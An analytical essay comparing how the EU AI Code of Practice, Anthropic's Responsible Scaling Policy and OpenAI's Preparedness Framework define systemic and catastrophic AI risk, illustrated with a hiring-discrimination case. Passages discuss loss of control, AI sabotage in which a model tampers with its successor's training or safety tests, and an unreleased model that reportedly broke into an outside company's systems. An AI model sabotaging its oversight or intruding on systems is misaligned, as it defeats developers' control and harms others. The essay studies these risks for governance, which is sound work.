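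Article 3(65) therefore covers a broad range of interests but, on the strict reading, uses a narrow baseline. Most of the argument over the Code was about whether the broad list has much effect when the baseline excludes half of it.

### From six risks to four

The experts published their first draft on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. DLA Piper's summary of the draft lists offensive cyber capabilities; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, objected that loss of control and loss of trust in the media were vague ideas with little evidence of severe risk, and that work on them could take resources from more obvious problems.

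The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December, introduced two tiers of risk. Signatories had to treat five risks as systemic: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, and loss of human oversight, which now included automated AI research. They only had to consider a second group, which included privacy, major accidents, economic stability and "single points of failures" caused by reliance on a few models.

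The draft's entry on discrimination closely matched the hiring example. It covered widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions, and products that inherit illegal patterns from a shared model. This includes level C, where every employer rejects the same applicant, provided the rejections follow sex, race or another protected trait. Torchio and Goodger report criticism that the draft made large-scale discrimination optional, but its text listed it as compulsory.

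The third draft of the code, published on 11 March 2025, made assessing discrimination optional (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). It kept four compulsory risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also committed signatories to "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough to need further work, which gave them considerable discretion over anything outside the four.

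The final text appeared on 10 July 2025. It kept the four compulsory risks but replaced the optional appendix with a procedure for finding other risks.

### Reasons for a short list

The drafters' legal argument was the strict reading of Article 3(65), and they have held to it since. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the final text, the experts who chaired the drafting call the link to frontier capabilities the core of the definition. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the chapter's duties and urged the Commission to say that these duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

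They also argued on practical grounds, describing the optional risks in the third draft as serious but "better addressed" by other laws, including the AI Act's own rules on AI systems, EU data protection law and the Digital Services Act. A provider does not know which employer will use its model, for which job or with what instructions, all of which affect whether anyone suffers discrimination. But it can test in its own laboratory whether the model gives working instructions for a nerve agent.

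Microsoft wanted to take this reasoning further. Its German subsidiary sent a paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, to the economy ministry on 8 April 2025, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). The paper asks for a list limited to risks that providers can assess at the level of the model. It would make harmful manipulation optional as well, because manipulation depends heavily on how a company builds and deploys a product, and because Article 5 already bans manipulative systems.

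Assessability doesn't explain why discrimination left the compulsory list, though it is a sensible criterion. The second draft listed assessability among the considerations for choosing the compulsory risks, and discrimination was one of the risks chosen. Providers can also test for discrimination, for example by giving a model thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. And if dependence on context were a reason for exclusion, manipulation should have been removed too, as Microsoft pointed out. The main change by March 2025 was in how the word "specific" was interpreted.

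Some critics thought even four risks were too many. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a comment from a company that hosts openly available models, accepted cyber offence as concrete and measurable but argued that the other three lacked evidence and belonged on the optional list. Models have improved so much since the comment was written in March 2025 that its doubts about weapons and loss of control now carry little weight. Its complaint about manipulation is still more convincing, because the draft left developers to define "harmful" and "manipulation", and their commercial interests may conflict with public health.

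### Objections to the short list

The critics attacked both arguments. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) describes the strict reading as requiring a causal link between frontier capabilities and each risk. The rules already apply only to the most advanced models. Requiring each risk to come from whatever makes a model advanced adds a second condition, which the group argues defeats the purpose of the rules, because thousands of products will use these models.

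It also argues that discrimination can pass the strict test. It cites research in which larger models understood African American English better than smaller ones did but could be more prejudiced against it. This is good evidence against the assumption that better models will be fairer, but weaker evidence that the risk is specific to frontier models, since a prejudice that grows with model size can exist in small models too.

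The group then reviews the other laws. The AI Act's rules on AI systems may not apply at all if a product built on the model is not high-risk. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms as "gatekeepers", doesn't require anyone to assess fundamental rights. Data protection law may apply to a model, but regulators decide that case by case.

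The group finds the most serious gap in Article 9, which excludes risks that the vendor of a high-risk screener cannot reasonably reduce. The model's provider can leave hiring discrimination to the vendor, and the vendor can reply that it cannot retrain a model it rents. This probably overstates the problem. Article 9 still requires the vendor to act, because it can test the model, hide applicants' names from it or change supplier. But the vendor cannot inspect the training data, and the code's third draft did not require the model's provider to tell vendors what it had done to detect bias.

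Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compared general-purpose models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle model that contains them. The EU also approves whole vehicle types, which makes the comparison slightly inexact but suggests that checks at one level are no reason to skip checks at the other.

Sixteen organisations and individuals, including both groups' European advocates, made a related case to the Commission in the 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning*. They opposed basing the Code on companies' existing safety policies, because only one of the policies the drafters cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. They also noted that if providers selected the risks, outside assessors would examine only those risks, so if a company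 left discrimination off its list, its assessors would have no duty to ask why.

On 25 March 2025, current and former legislators who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, in a letter that Fortune (2025) published in full. The first signatory was Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators. Their objection should have worried the drafters more than any other, because they said they had never intended to make the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. In their view, the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks providers must assess. They argued that a model's capability or reach determines whether the rules cover it, and that the provider of a covered model must assess every risk listed in Article 3(65).

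The legislators did not quite enact this arrangement, though it would be a clean way to organise the law and the Digital Services Act works much like it. Under that Act, a platform qualifies by size and then has to assess a fixed list of risks. In the AI Act, the rules for deciding which models qualify are in Article 51, but the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" are in the definition of the risk itself. The legislators' letter quotes the list of interests but passes over the definition's opening words. They also correctly argued that a code may not rewrite essential parts of a law, but that principle would equally prevent a code from removing a condition that the law contains.

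Neither side has a decisive argument from the text. The strict reading fits the opening words better, while the loose one better fits the recitals, the Act's stated purpose and its negotiators' recollections. Benifei suggested to Fortune that the political climate might have contributed to the change. Torchio and Goodger report that companies repeatedly threatened not to sign and that US officials tried to influence the Code. This doesn't prove that the drafters chose their reading for political reasons, but it helps explain why a shorter list was attractive in the spring of 2025.

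### How Appendix 1 works

In the final text, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, give signatories two routes for identifying systemic risks. Four "specified" risks count automatically:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
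- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at important decision-makers

For all other risks, the provider lists those that could stem from its model and might be systemic, analyses their nature and sources, and decides which are systemic. The list starts from five types of risk, one for each interest in Article 3(65): public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Providers must also draw on the examples in the appendix, which include non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, economic security, democratic processes and concentration of power.

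The analysis then uses two sets of characteristics. Three are "essential", and they restate the rest of Article 3(65). The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale across the value chain. Six more are "contributing" characteristics:

- The risk grows with the model's capabilities.
- It grows with the model's reach.
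- It can materialise faster than people can respond.
- It can set off other risks.
- It is hard or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

The appendix doesn't specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs, or whether several of them can make up for a missing essential one, though the word "essential" suggests they can't.

The final version of the code drops the old tiers of systemic risk but still distinguishes between risks. A provider has to assess the four specified risks whatever it thinks of them, but it can rule out the rest. Torchio and Goodger are therefore too generous when they welcome the final version for no longer making such distinctions. The final version does improve on the third draft in another way, because a signatory now has to start with a broad list that includes discrimination, work through it, and document the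 process.

The specified risks are mostly narrow. The entries on weapons and cyberattacks refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, which is counterfactual uplift. The entry on manipulation could cover harm to a whole electorate, but only if the distortion is strategic. If public debate gets worse because millions of people ask chatbots for summaries and receive slightly wrong ones, the harm falls outside this entry however large it becomes, because the distortion isn't part of anyone's strategy.

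The Code also uses marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to what others already pose. A provider can skip outside evaluation of a systemic risk if its model is "similarly safe" to a reference model, which can be one released before the Code's publication. The provider must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable. This avoids duplicated work on weapons risks, but if older models share a bias, it could make that bias the standard of safety unless someone has already shown it to be unacceptable.

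### Discrimination, job loss and the hiring example

Suppose a provider releases an advanced model, and many vendors use it to build tools for screening job applicants that score women lower. Discrimination goes on the initial list of risks because the appendix names it. It also meets two of the essential conditions, because bias in the model would spread to every product that relied on it, and the impact on the market would be significant if those products screened a large share of Europe's job applicants. Under the Code, providers should project current adoption rates forward, so a provider can't dismiss the risk because few employers use the model yet.

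Hiring discrimination probably fails the capability condition because it does not require a frontier model. The pymetrics models could only score online games, yet some of them put Black applicants at a disadvantage. The appendix also separates capabilities (what a model can do) from propensities (what it tends to do), and it lists discriminatory bias as a propensity. A provider that reads "specific to high-impact capabilities" literally can therefore treat bias as a cause that the condition does not cover.

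A more cautious provider could reach the opposite result. If its model can run a whole recruitment process, including the interviews, employers may let it make decisions that no earlier model could have made. Discrimination in those decisions would depend on the new capability. The Code permits this reasoning but doesn't require it, so two companies with equally biased models could both follow the procedure honestly, yet only one would have to address the bias.

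The appendix doesn't mention employment, but "economic security" and "society as a whole" should be enough to put job loss on the initial list. Job loss also fits the capability condition better, even though it is far harder to trace to any one model. A company can replace its bookkeepers only if the available models are capable enough, and last year's might not have been. Widespread job loss would affect the EU market and would spread through every product that uses the model. It would also have several of the contributing characteristics, since it grows with capability and reach and may be hard to reverse.

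The words "stemming from the model" are hard to apply to job losses. Suppose five providers offer models that can do a bookkeeper's work. If one withdrew its model, employers would switch to the other four, and nearly all the same jobs would still be lost. Each provider can truthfully say that its own model makes almost no difference, as each of the ten employers could at level C. Under a material contribution test, all five would count as causes, but the Code doesn't specify which test applies. A provider could also dispute that job loss is a harm, because economies normally lose some jobs and gain others, and there is no agreed default for how many jobs there should be.

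Even if a provider kept job loss on its list, the next steps would be poorly suited to it. Signatories write scenarios for each systemic risk, evaluate the model and estimate the risk. An evaluation can measure how well the model does bookkeeping, but the number of bookkeepers who lose their jobs also depends on wages, labour law and the demand for bookkeeping once it becomes cheaper. A provider could estimate that number with the help of economists, but the estimate is unlikely to be as precise as a laboratory test.

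The procedure does not apply to the original hiring example, because pymetrics did not use a general-purpose model. In the version with a rented model, levels A and B still fall outside it, since one rejected applicant has no significant impact on the EU market, whether or not a recruiter made the final decision. At level C, the Code could have addressed a pattern across employers that the rules on high-risk systems cannot. When ten employers buy from ten vendors that all rent the same model, no employer or vendor can see the pattern, and the model's provider is the only company connected to all of them.

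But a lockout comes from sharing a model, and sharing a mediocre one would do as much damage. On the strict reading, a lockout is therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities and does not count as a systemic risk. The second draft would have required the provider to assess it if the shared errors amounted to illegal discrimination, and to consider it as a single point of failure if they were arbitrary. The final text has no example that clearly fits arbitrary errors. Market-wide changes, at level D, face the same obstacle as job loss, and people learning to game a screen may also have little to do with how advanced the model is.

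### Wider uses of the term

Researchers outside the drafting process use "systemic risk" much more broadly than the Code does. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024), based on 86 papers selected from 1,781 documents, lists 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 contributing sources. The categories include loss of control and security, which overlap with the Code's specified risks, as well as discrimination, the economy, the environment, governance and concentrations of power. Job loss, which the Code never mentions, falls under the economy.

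Their taxonomy is broad largely because of how they paraphrase the law. They say they follow the AI Act's definition, but they describe it as covering large-scale threats that can affect entire societies or economies and leave out the capability condition. With that condition restored, much of the taxonomy would be open to the same challenge as discrimination. The 13 risks also reflect what academics write about, so the list is more useful for finding risks an assessor might overlook than for judging how likely or serious each one is.

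The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts writes for governments, does not fully support either side. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, also chaired one of the Code's working groups. The 2025 edition treats labour markets, unequal access to AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright as systemic risks, and the Center for Democracy & Technology cited it as evidence that the Code's third draft was out of line with international opinion. However, that edition defines systemic risks as broader societal risks that go beyond the capabilities of individual models, which is nearly the reverse of the definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act, and it notes that the Act uses the term differently. It also discusses bias under malfunctions, so it supports the view that discrimination matters but not the view that it is a systemic risk.

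The second edition, from February 2026, discusses two systemic risks, one to labour markets and one to human autonomy. It finds no clear effect of AI on overall employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in certain exposed occupations. This is level D of the hiring example, and a provider could start with this evidence to justify putting job loss on its list. The Code tells signatories to consider evidence that is not tied to any particular model, so the lack of a traceable path does not justify ignoring job loss at that stage.

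### Signatories and the AI Office

Most large Western providers signed the Code, but Meta refused. There is little public evidence of how the signatories treat risks outside the specified four, partly because the full safety framework and the report on each model go only to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models. The public gets summaries at most. A summary need not list the risks that a provider considered and rejected, so the public may not learn whether the provider considered discrimination or job loss.

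METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives one indication of current practice. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the document is a template for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code. It covers the four specified risks and any others specific to the model's capabilities, so a company that copied it would adopt the strict reading without having to argue for it. Companies have little commercial reason to go further. OpenAI had even removed manipulation, one of the four risks the Code specifies, from its own framework three months before the final Code appeared.

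The AI Office promised signatories a lenient first year, according to Torchio and Goodger. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not seem to have published any decision on whether a provider left a systemic risk off its list. It could begin by requesting the initial lists and the reasons for each deletion, which signatories should already have on file.

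Torchio and Goodger expect the next review of the Code by 2027 and want that review to add discrimination to the appendix. A revision would guide only the companies that sign it. Meta and any other provider outside the Code must apply Article 3(65) directly, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of "specific".

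## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

The EU's Code draws partly on safety policies that AI companies had already written for themselves. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one of the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do. If a model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company must protect it better against theft and misuse. The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic's board can change it.

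Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, over which it widened its definition of a catastrophe and loosened its promises about preventing one. The latest, version 3.4, took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

### Devastation that a model "directly causes"

The 2023 policy covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic's announcement described as risks "where an AI model directly causes large scale devastation". In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) set the scale at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also added a but-for test, which limited these risks to devastation that "wouldn't have occurred without" the model. A footnote placed "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role" outside the document's scope, though Anthropic considered them important.

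The word "directly" is puzzling here because one of Anthropic's main examples was a terrorist or a state using a model to make a biological weapon. That harm depends on a person's free and deliberate decision, and a court might well find that the decision breaks the causal chain. "Directly" seems instead to exclude damage that builds up through many people's ordinary use of AI, such as a slow loss of trust in the news.

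A but-for test also needs a baseline. For misuse, Anthropic compared its models with search engines and textbooks. The baseline could change if dangerous information became easier to find, but other companies' language models did not count. If three companies sold models that all gave the same working recipe for a nerve agent, each could say, like the providers of the bookkeeping models, that its own model made no difference. Anthropic gave up that defence in advance to avoid a "race to the bottom".

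Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) set two main capability thresholds, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and a new one for models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher or dramatically speed up AI development. The new threshold was a first step away from direct damage, because speeding up research does not itself harm anyone. The danger comes from what later models might do and from how little time people might have to prepare for them. Anthropic listed cyberattacks for further study and mentioned highly persuasive models only in a footnote, saying it did not yet understand that risk well enough.

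### The 2026 definition

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. A footnote in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves the term for the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, such as threats to human existence and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The definition no longer includes the word "directly" or the but-for test. The four later versions kept the footnote unchanged.

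The new definition covers more causes and more interests. A "global system" could be finance, trade or the relations between nuclear powers, and any of these could break down without a traceable death. It may be narrower, however, about the size of the harm. A chemical attack that killed 3,000 people clearly counted in 2023, but it is debatable whether it is among the most severe harms that advanced AI could do.

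Anthropic says it uses the term in its "plain meaning" and deals separately with laws that set numerical limits, such as California's. A plain meaning can cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. It also leaves Anthropic to decide what the term covers, and an outsider would find it hard to prove the company wrong.

### How the thresholds link a model to a harm

In practice, the thresholds matter more than the footnote because they determine when Anthropic plans stronger safeguards. The four thresholds in Version 3.0 rest on quite different ideas of causation.

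Two thresholds apply to models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The higher one originally covered help to teams backed by experts and pursuing weapons far worse than COVID-19. Both thresholds concern indirect harm and are based on counterfactual uplift, which is how much the model adds to what people could do without it.

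Anthropic rewrote the higher threshold in May 2026, and the current text is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model now meets the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means. Fixing the year is a good idea because, if assessors compared each model with the one before it, ten small steps could turn a useless assistant into an expert without any step looking significant. A fixed year also keeps rivals' current models out of the comparison, as the 2023 policy did.

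The third threshold covers sabotage by an AI system. A system crosses this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The policy's main near-term concern is that a model used inside an AI company might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

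The policy doesn't require a catastrophe to happen, because raising the odds of one is itself the problem. If a model tampers with its successor's safety tests, it might raise the chance of a later catastrophe from 10% to 15%. Out of 100 such cases, 15 would end in catastrophe, but ten of those would have happened anyway, so the tampering accounts for a third. After any one of these catastrophes, a court deciding on the balance of probabilities would conclude that the tampering probably wasn't the cause. The policy can still count the tampering if a rise of that size is "substantial". *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on the models deployed in summer 2025, used a similar test that covered misaligned actions that "substantially contribute to later catastrophic outcomes", which is close to material contribution.

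The last threshold, automated research, is the furthest from the 2023 definition. It covers AI that could replace or dramatically accelerate large teams of top researchers in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI, where fast progress might threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For example, one country's laboratories might complete a decade of weapons research in two years, and a rival might attack before it falls too far behind. The harm would come from the speed of the research as a whole and from how governments reacted to it, even if no model malfunctioned and no user broke a rule.

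For now Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. Version 3.0 set the line at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. This proved hard to apply, and Anthropic revised it in April and again in July. Under version 3.4, one way to meet the threshold is for models to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other way has several conditions:

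- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. If models normally improve ninefold a year on some measure of scale, the doubled rate is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.
- The doubling holds against both the rate it would expect, and the fastest sustained rate it has seen, without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
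- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

The third condition is a material contribution test with a low standard of proof, since "plausible" is enough. The last condition makes the threshold narrower than a but-for test would. If AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools but holds steady with them, the tools have doubled the rate from what it would otherwise have been. Anthropic decided in July that this would not meet the threshold, because it is looking for a feedback loop in which AI makes AI research ever faster, and a steady rate is not a sign of one.

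### From Anthropic's own risk to everyone's

Version 1.0 committed Anthropic to pause training or delay new models whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same period, calls this perhaps the policy's most notable feature and stresses that the company was acting "unilaterally". In version 2.0, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept this promise, which did not depend on what rivals did.

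Version 3.0 replaced this promise because of a collective-action argument. Any advanced developer's models could cause a catastrophe, so the danger to the public depends on every developer. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the danger from their models remains, and the careful developer falls behind and can no longer do useful safety research on the most advanced systems. The companies with the weakest protections then "set the pace", and the world may be less safe than if nobody had stopped. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

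The argument depends on how much a careful company restrains the others by continuing to develop AI. Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer stops and the others carry on as before, it falls to about 7.8%. Stopping increases the overall risk only if it raises the other four developers' chances from 2% to more than about 2.5% each, although a smaller increase would be enough if the developer that stopped had been the safest.

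Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has influenced its rivals. In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. But that first policy contained the unilateral promise, so this evidence supports keeping the promise at least as strongly as dropping it.

Anthropic's practical reasons are stronger. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but those results don't show that the risk is high either. Longer laboratory trials finish after more powerful models have come out. Governments have been slow to act. A single company may also be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later models would need. Anthropic cites a report in which RAND, a US research organisation, judged that the highest level of model security was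 "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations on its own. The company's plans appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments".

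### Objections and replies

The obvious objection is that a promise to be careful only if everyone else is careful offers the least protection when others are careless, which is when it is most needed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) read the company's October share filing as confirming that it will not slow development on its own. He also highlighted its business plan, which he summarised as using AI to build better AI, and its claim that it would otherwise lose to competitors. If he is right, the company's commercial success depends on the same development that the automated research threshold is meant to detect. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) granted that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation requires.

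Anthropic's 2023 footnote supports the critics. In it, Anthropic refused to treat rivals' dangerous models as an excuse because it feared that every company would reason the same way. The collective-action argument doesn't remove that fear, because if five companies each conclude that stopping alone is pointless, none of them will stop.

Anthropic can reply that it remains free to pause, and that since April 2026 the policy has included a statement that it would "strongly consider" doing so. It has also made promises that depend on its competitors. If it has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument,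 it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

These promises cover the two easiest situations. Neither applies in the situation that the collective-action argument describes, a close race with one careless competitor, because Anthropic then has no clear lead and not all its competitors are safe.

Non-binding goals can still influence what a company does. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company finished one of its goals in October 2026, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, and aimed to match what hundreds of outside participants could find when offered rewards. But a company chooses goals it expects to reach, so meeting them is weak evidence of what it would do if safety required a costly delay.

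In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), sets out principles for AI laws to supplement the company's voluntary steps. He argues that the danger depends partly on whether developers are willing or required to hold a model back. A law that bound every developer would solve the collective-action problem, but the argument for legislation does not settle what Anthropic should do in a close race before such a law exists.

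### Risk Reports

Anthropic has mostly replaced the old promise with disclosure. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that covers its models, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. The report must give the absolute risk for each threat, even if rivals' models pose the same risk.

Anthropic considers marginal risk after assessing the risk from the whole industry. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high, it may defend going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' systems pose much of that risk anyway. It must then describe how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to govern the company. This provision largely abandons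 the 2023 rule about rivals' models, although readers can at least see the absolute risk alongside the justification. OpenAI's policy also has a marginal-risk clause.

The first report came out in February 2026. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, divides its case about misaligned models into eight numbered claims so that critics can challenge a specific step. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the coverage of both absolute and marginal risk but found it odd that cyberattacks were still not among the main threats.

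### The automated research threshold in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended its share prospectus to state that it had met the automated research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the filing with earlier drafts and with the company's other documents. Anthropic based its decision that the threshold had been met on expectations about future models and the overall rate of progress. On 9 November, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to count a doubling that it only expects.

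Much of the earlier disagreement was about how much progress had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two and attributed the 2025 speedup mainly to causes other than AI, but called its models a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR, which saw the private version, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

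According to AP (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That speedup alone would not meet the threshold, because more chips and more staff also speed up research. Outsiders can do little to check how much of the speedup came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. Broader causal claims depend more on a company's private records, which in this case are also trade secrets.

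Anthropic's commitments for models that cross the AI research threshold loosened considerably between versions 2.0 and 3.4. Under version 2.0, such a model needed at least the company's stricter security standard. Anthropic also expected to require protection against theft by states and a strong case that the model was not pursuing goals of its own. In version 3.4, protection against the strongest attackers and a strong argument about dangerous goals are recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's own plan contains useful measures, but none of them obliges it to stop. The company plans to fund ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and search them for signs of trouble, test its models' behaviour systematically, and publish the results with outside review.

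The loosening is uneven. For the lower weapons threshold, where the causal path runs from one model to one attacker, Anthropic still commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections regardless of what rivals do. The collective-action argument also applies to this threshold, since an attacker could use a rival's model instead. Anthropic probably kept the commitment because it has had those protections in place since May 2025 and found them affordable.

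### What the policy leaves to other documents

Anthropic leaves other harms to its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and to its research on societal impacts. In 2024 it said the Usage Policy banned misinformation, incitement to violence, hateful behaviour, fraud and abuse. The 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy also mentioned separate work on bias and privacy.

The hiring example falls outside the Responsible Scaling Policy at levels A, B and C, even if the vendor builds its screener on Claude, because losing one job or ten is nowhere near a catastrophe. The Usage Policy might stop an employer that deliberately used the model to exclude women. That policy is less suited to level C because it applies to each customer separately, and ten employers who each use a flawed screener in good faith may all be following it.

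Level D, the change across the whole market, would fall under the societal impacts research, which can measure a fall in entry-level hiring but sets no threshold for action. If entry-level work collapsed in many countries at once, the result might count as "fundamental destabilization of global systems" on a plain reading. But none of the four thresholds refers to employment, so the collapse would not trigger any safeguard. The policy lets Risk Reports cover threats beyond those behind the thresholds, and it requires Anthropic to explain how it chose the threats covered. Anthropic could therefore add labour markets to its next report without amending the policy.

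## OpenAI's five criteria and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI published its policy on catastrophic risks, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. In April 2025 it rewrote the policy, adding five criteria for deciding which dangers the policy covers and removing persuasion, one of the four dangers on the original list.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories" of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests its most advanced models in these areas before releasing them. If a model reaches the "High" threshold in any category, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt further development until it has specified them.

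These thresholds can delay training. In August 2026 OpenAI found early evidence that a model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Another of its unreleased models had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two events led it to pause part of its training for two weeks and to keep its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI has no thresholds for dangers it doesn't track, so no test result for those dangers can require it to stop.

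### What the criteria exclude

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The scale is close to the one Anthropic used in 2023, but OpenAI's definition leaves out Anthropic's word "directly". It also doesn't require a single event, so losses that build up over several years could count.

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five criteria:

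- Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: a plausible scenario leads to harm on the scale above.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome (at that scale, by that kind of actor or for that cost) with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as a baseline.
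- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure can put it right.

The plausibility criterion excludes the fewest risks, because people can explain how almost any outcome they fear might happen. It mainly removes dangers that make people uneasy but that nobody can describe in specific terms.

The measurability criterion excludes much more, including harms as severe as a nuclear explosion. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons in the same rewrite, explaining that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so it cannot fully study the risk on its own. It moved these weapons to a second list, "Research Categories", for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria.

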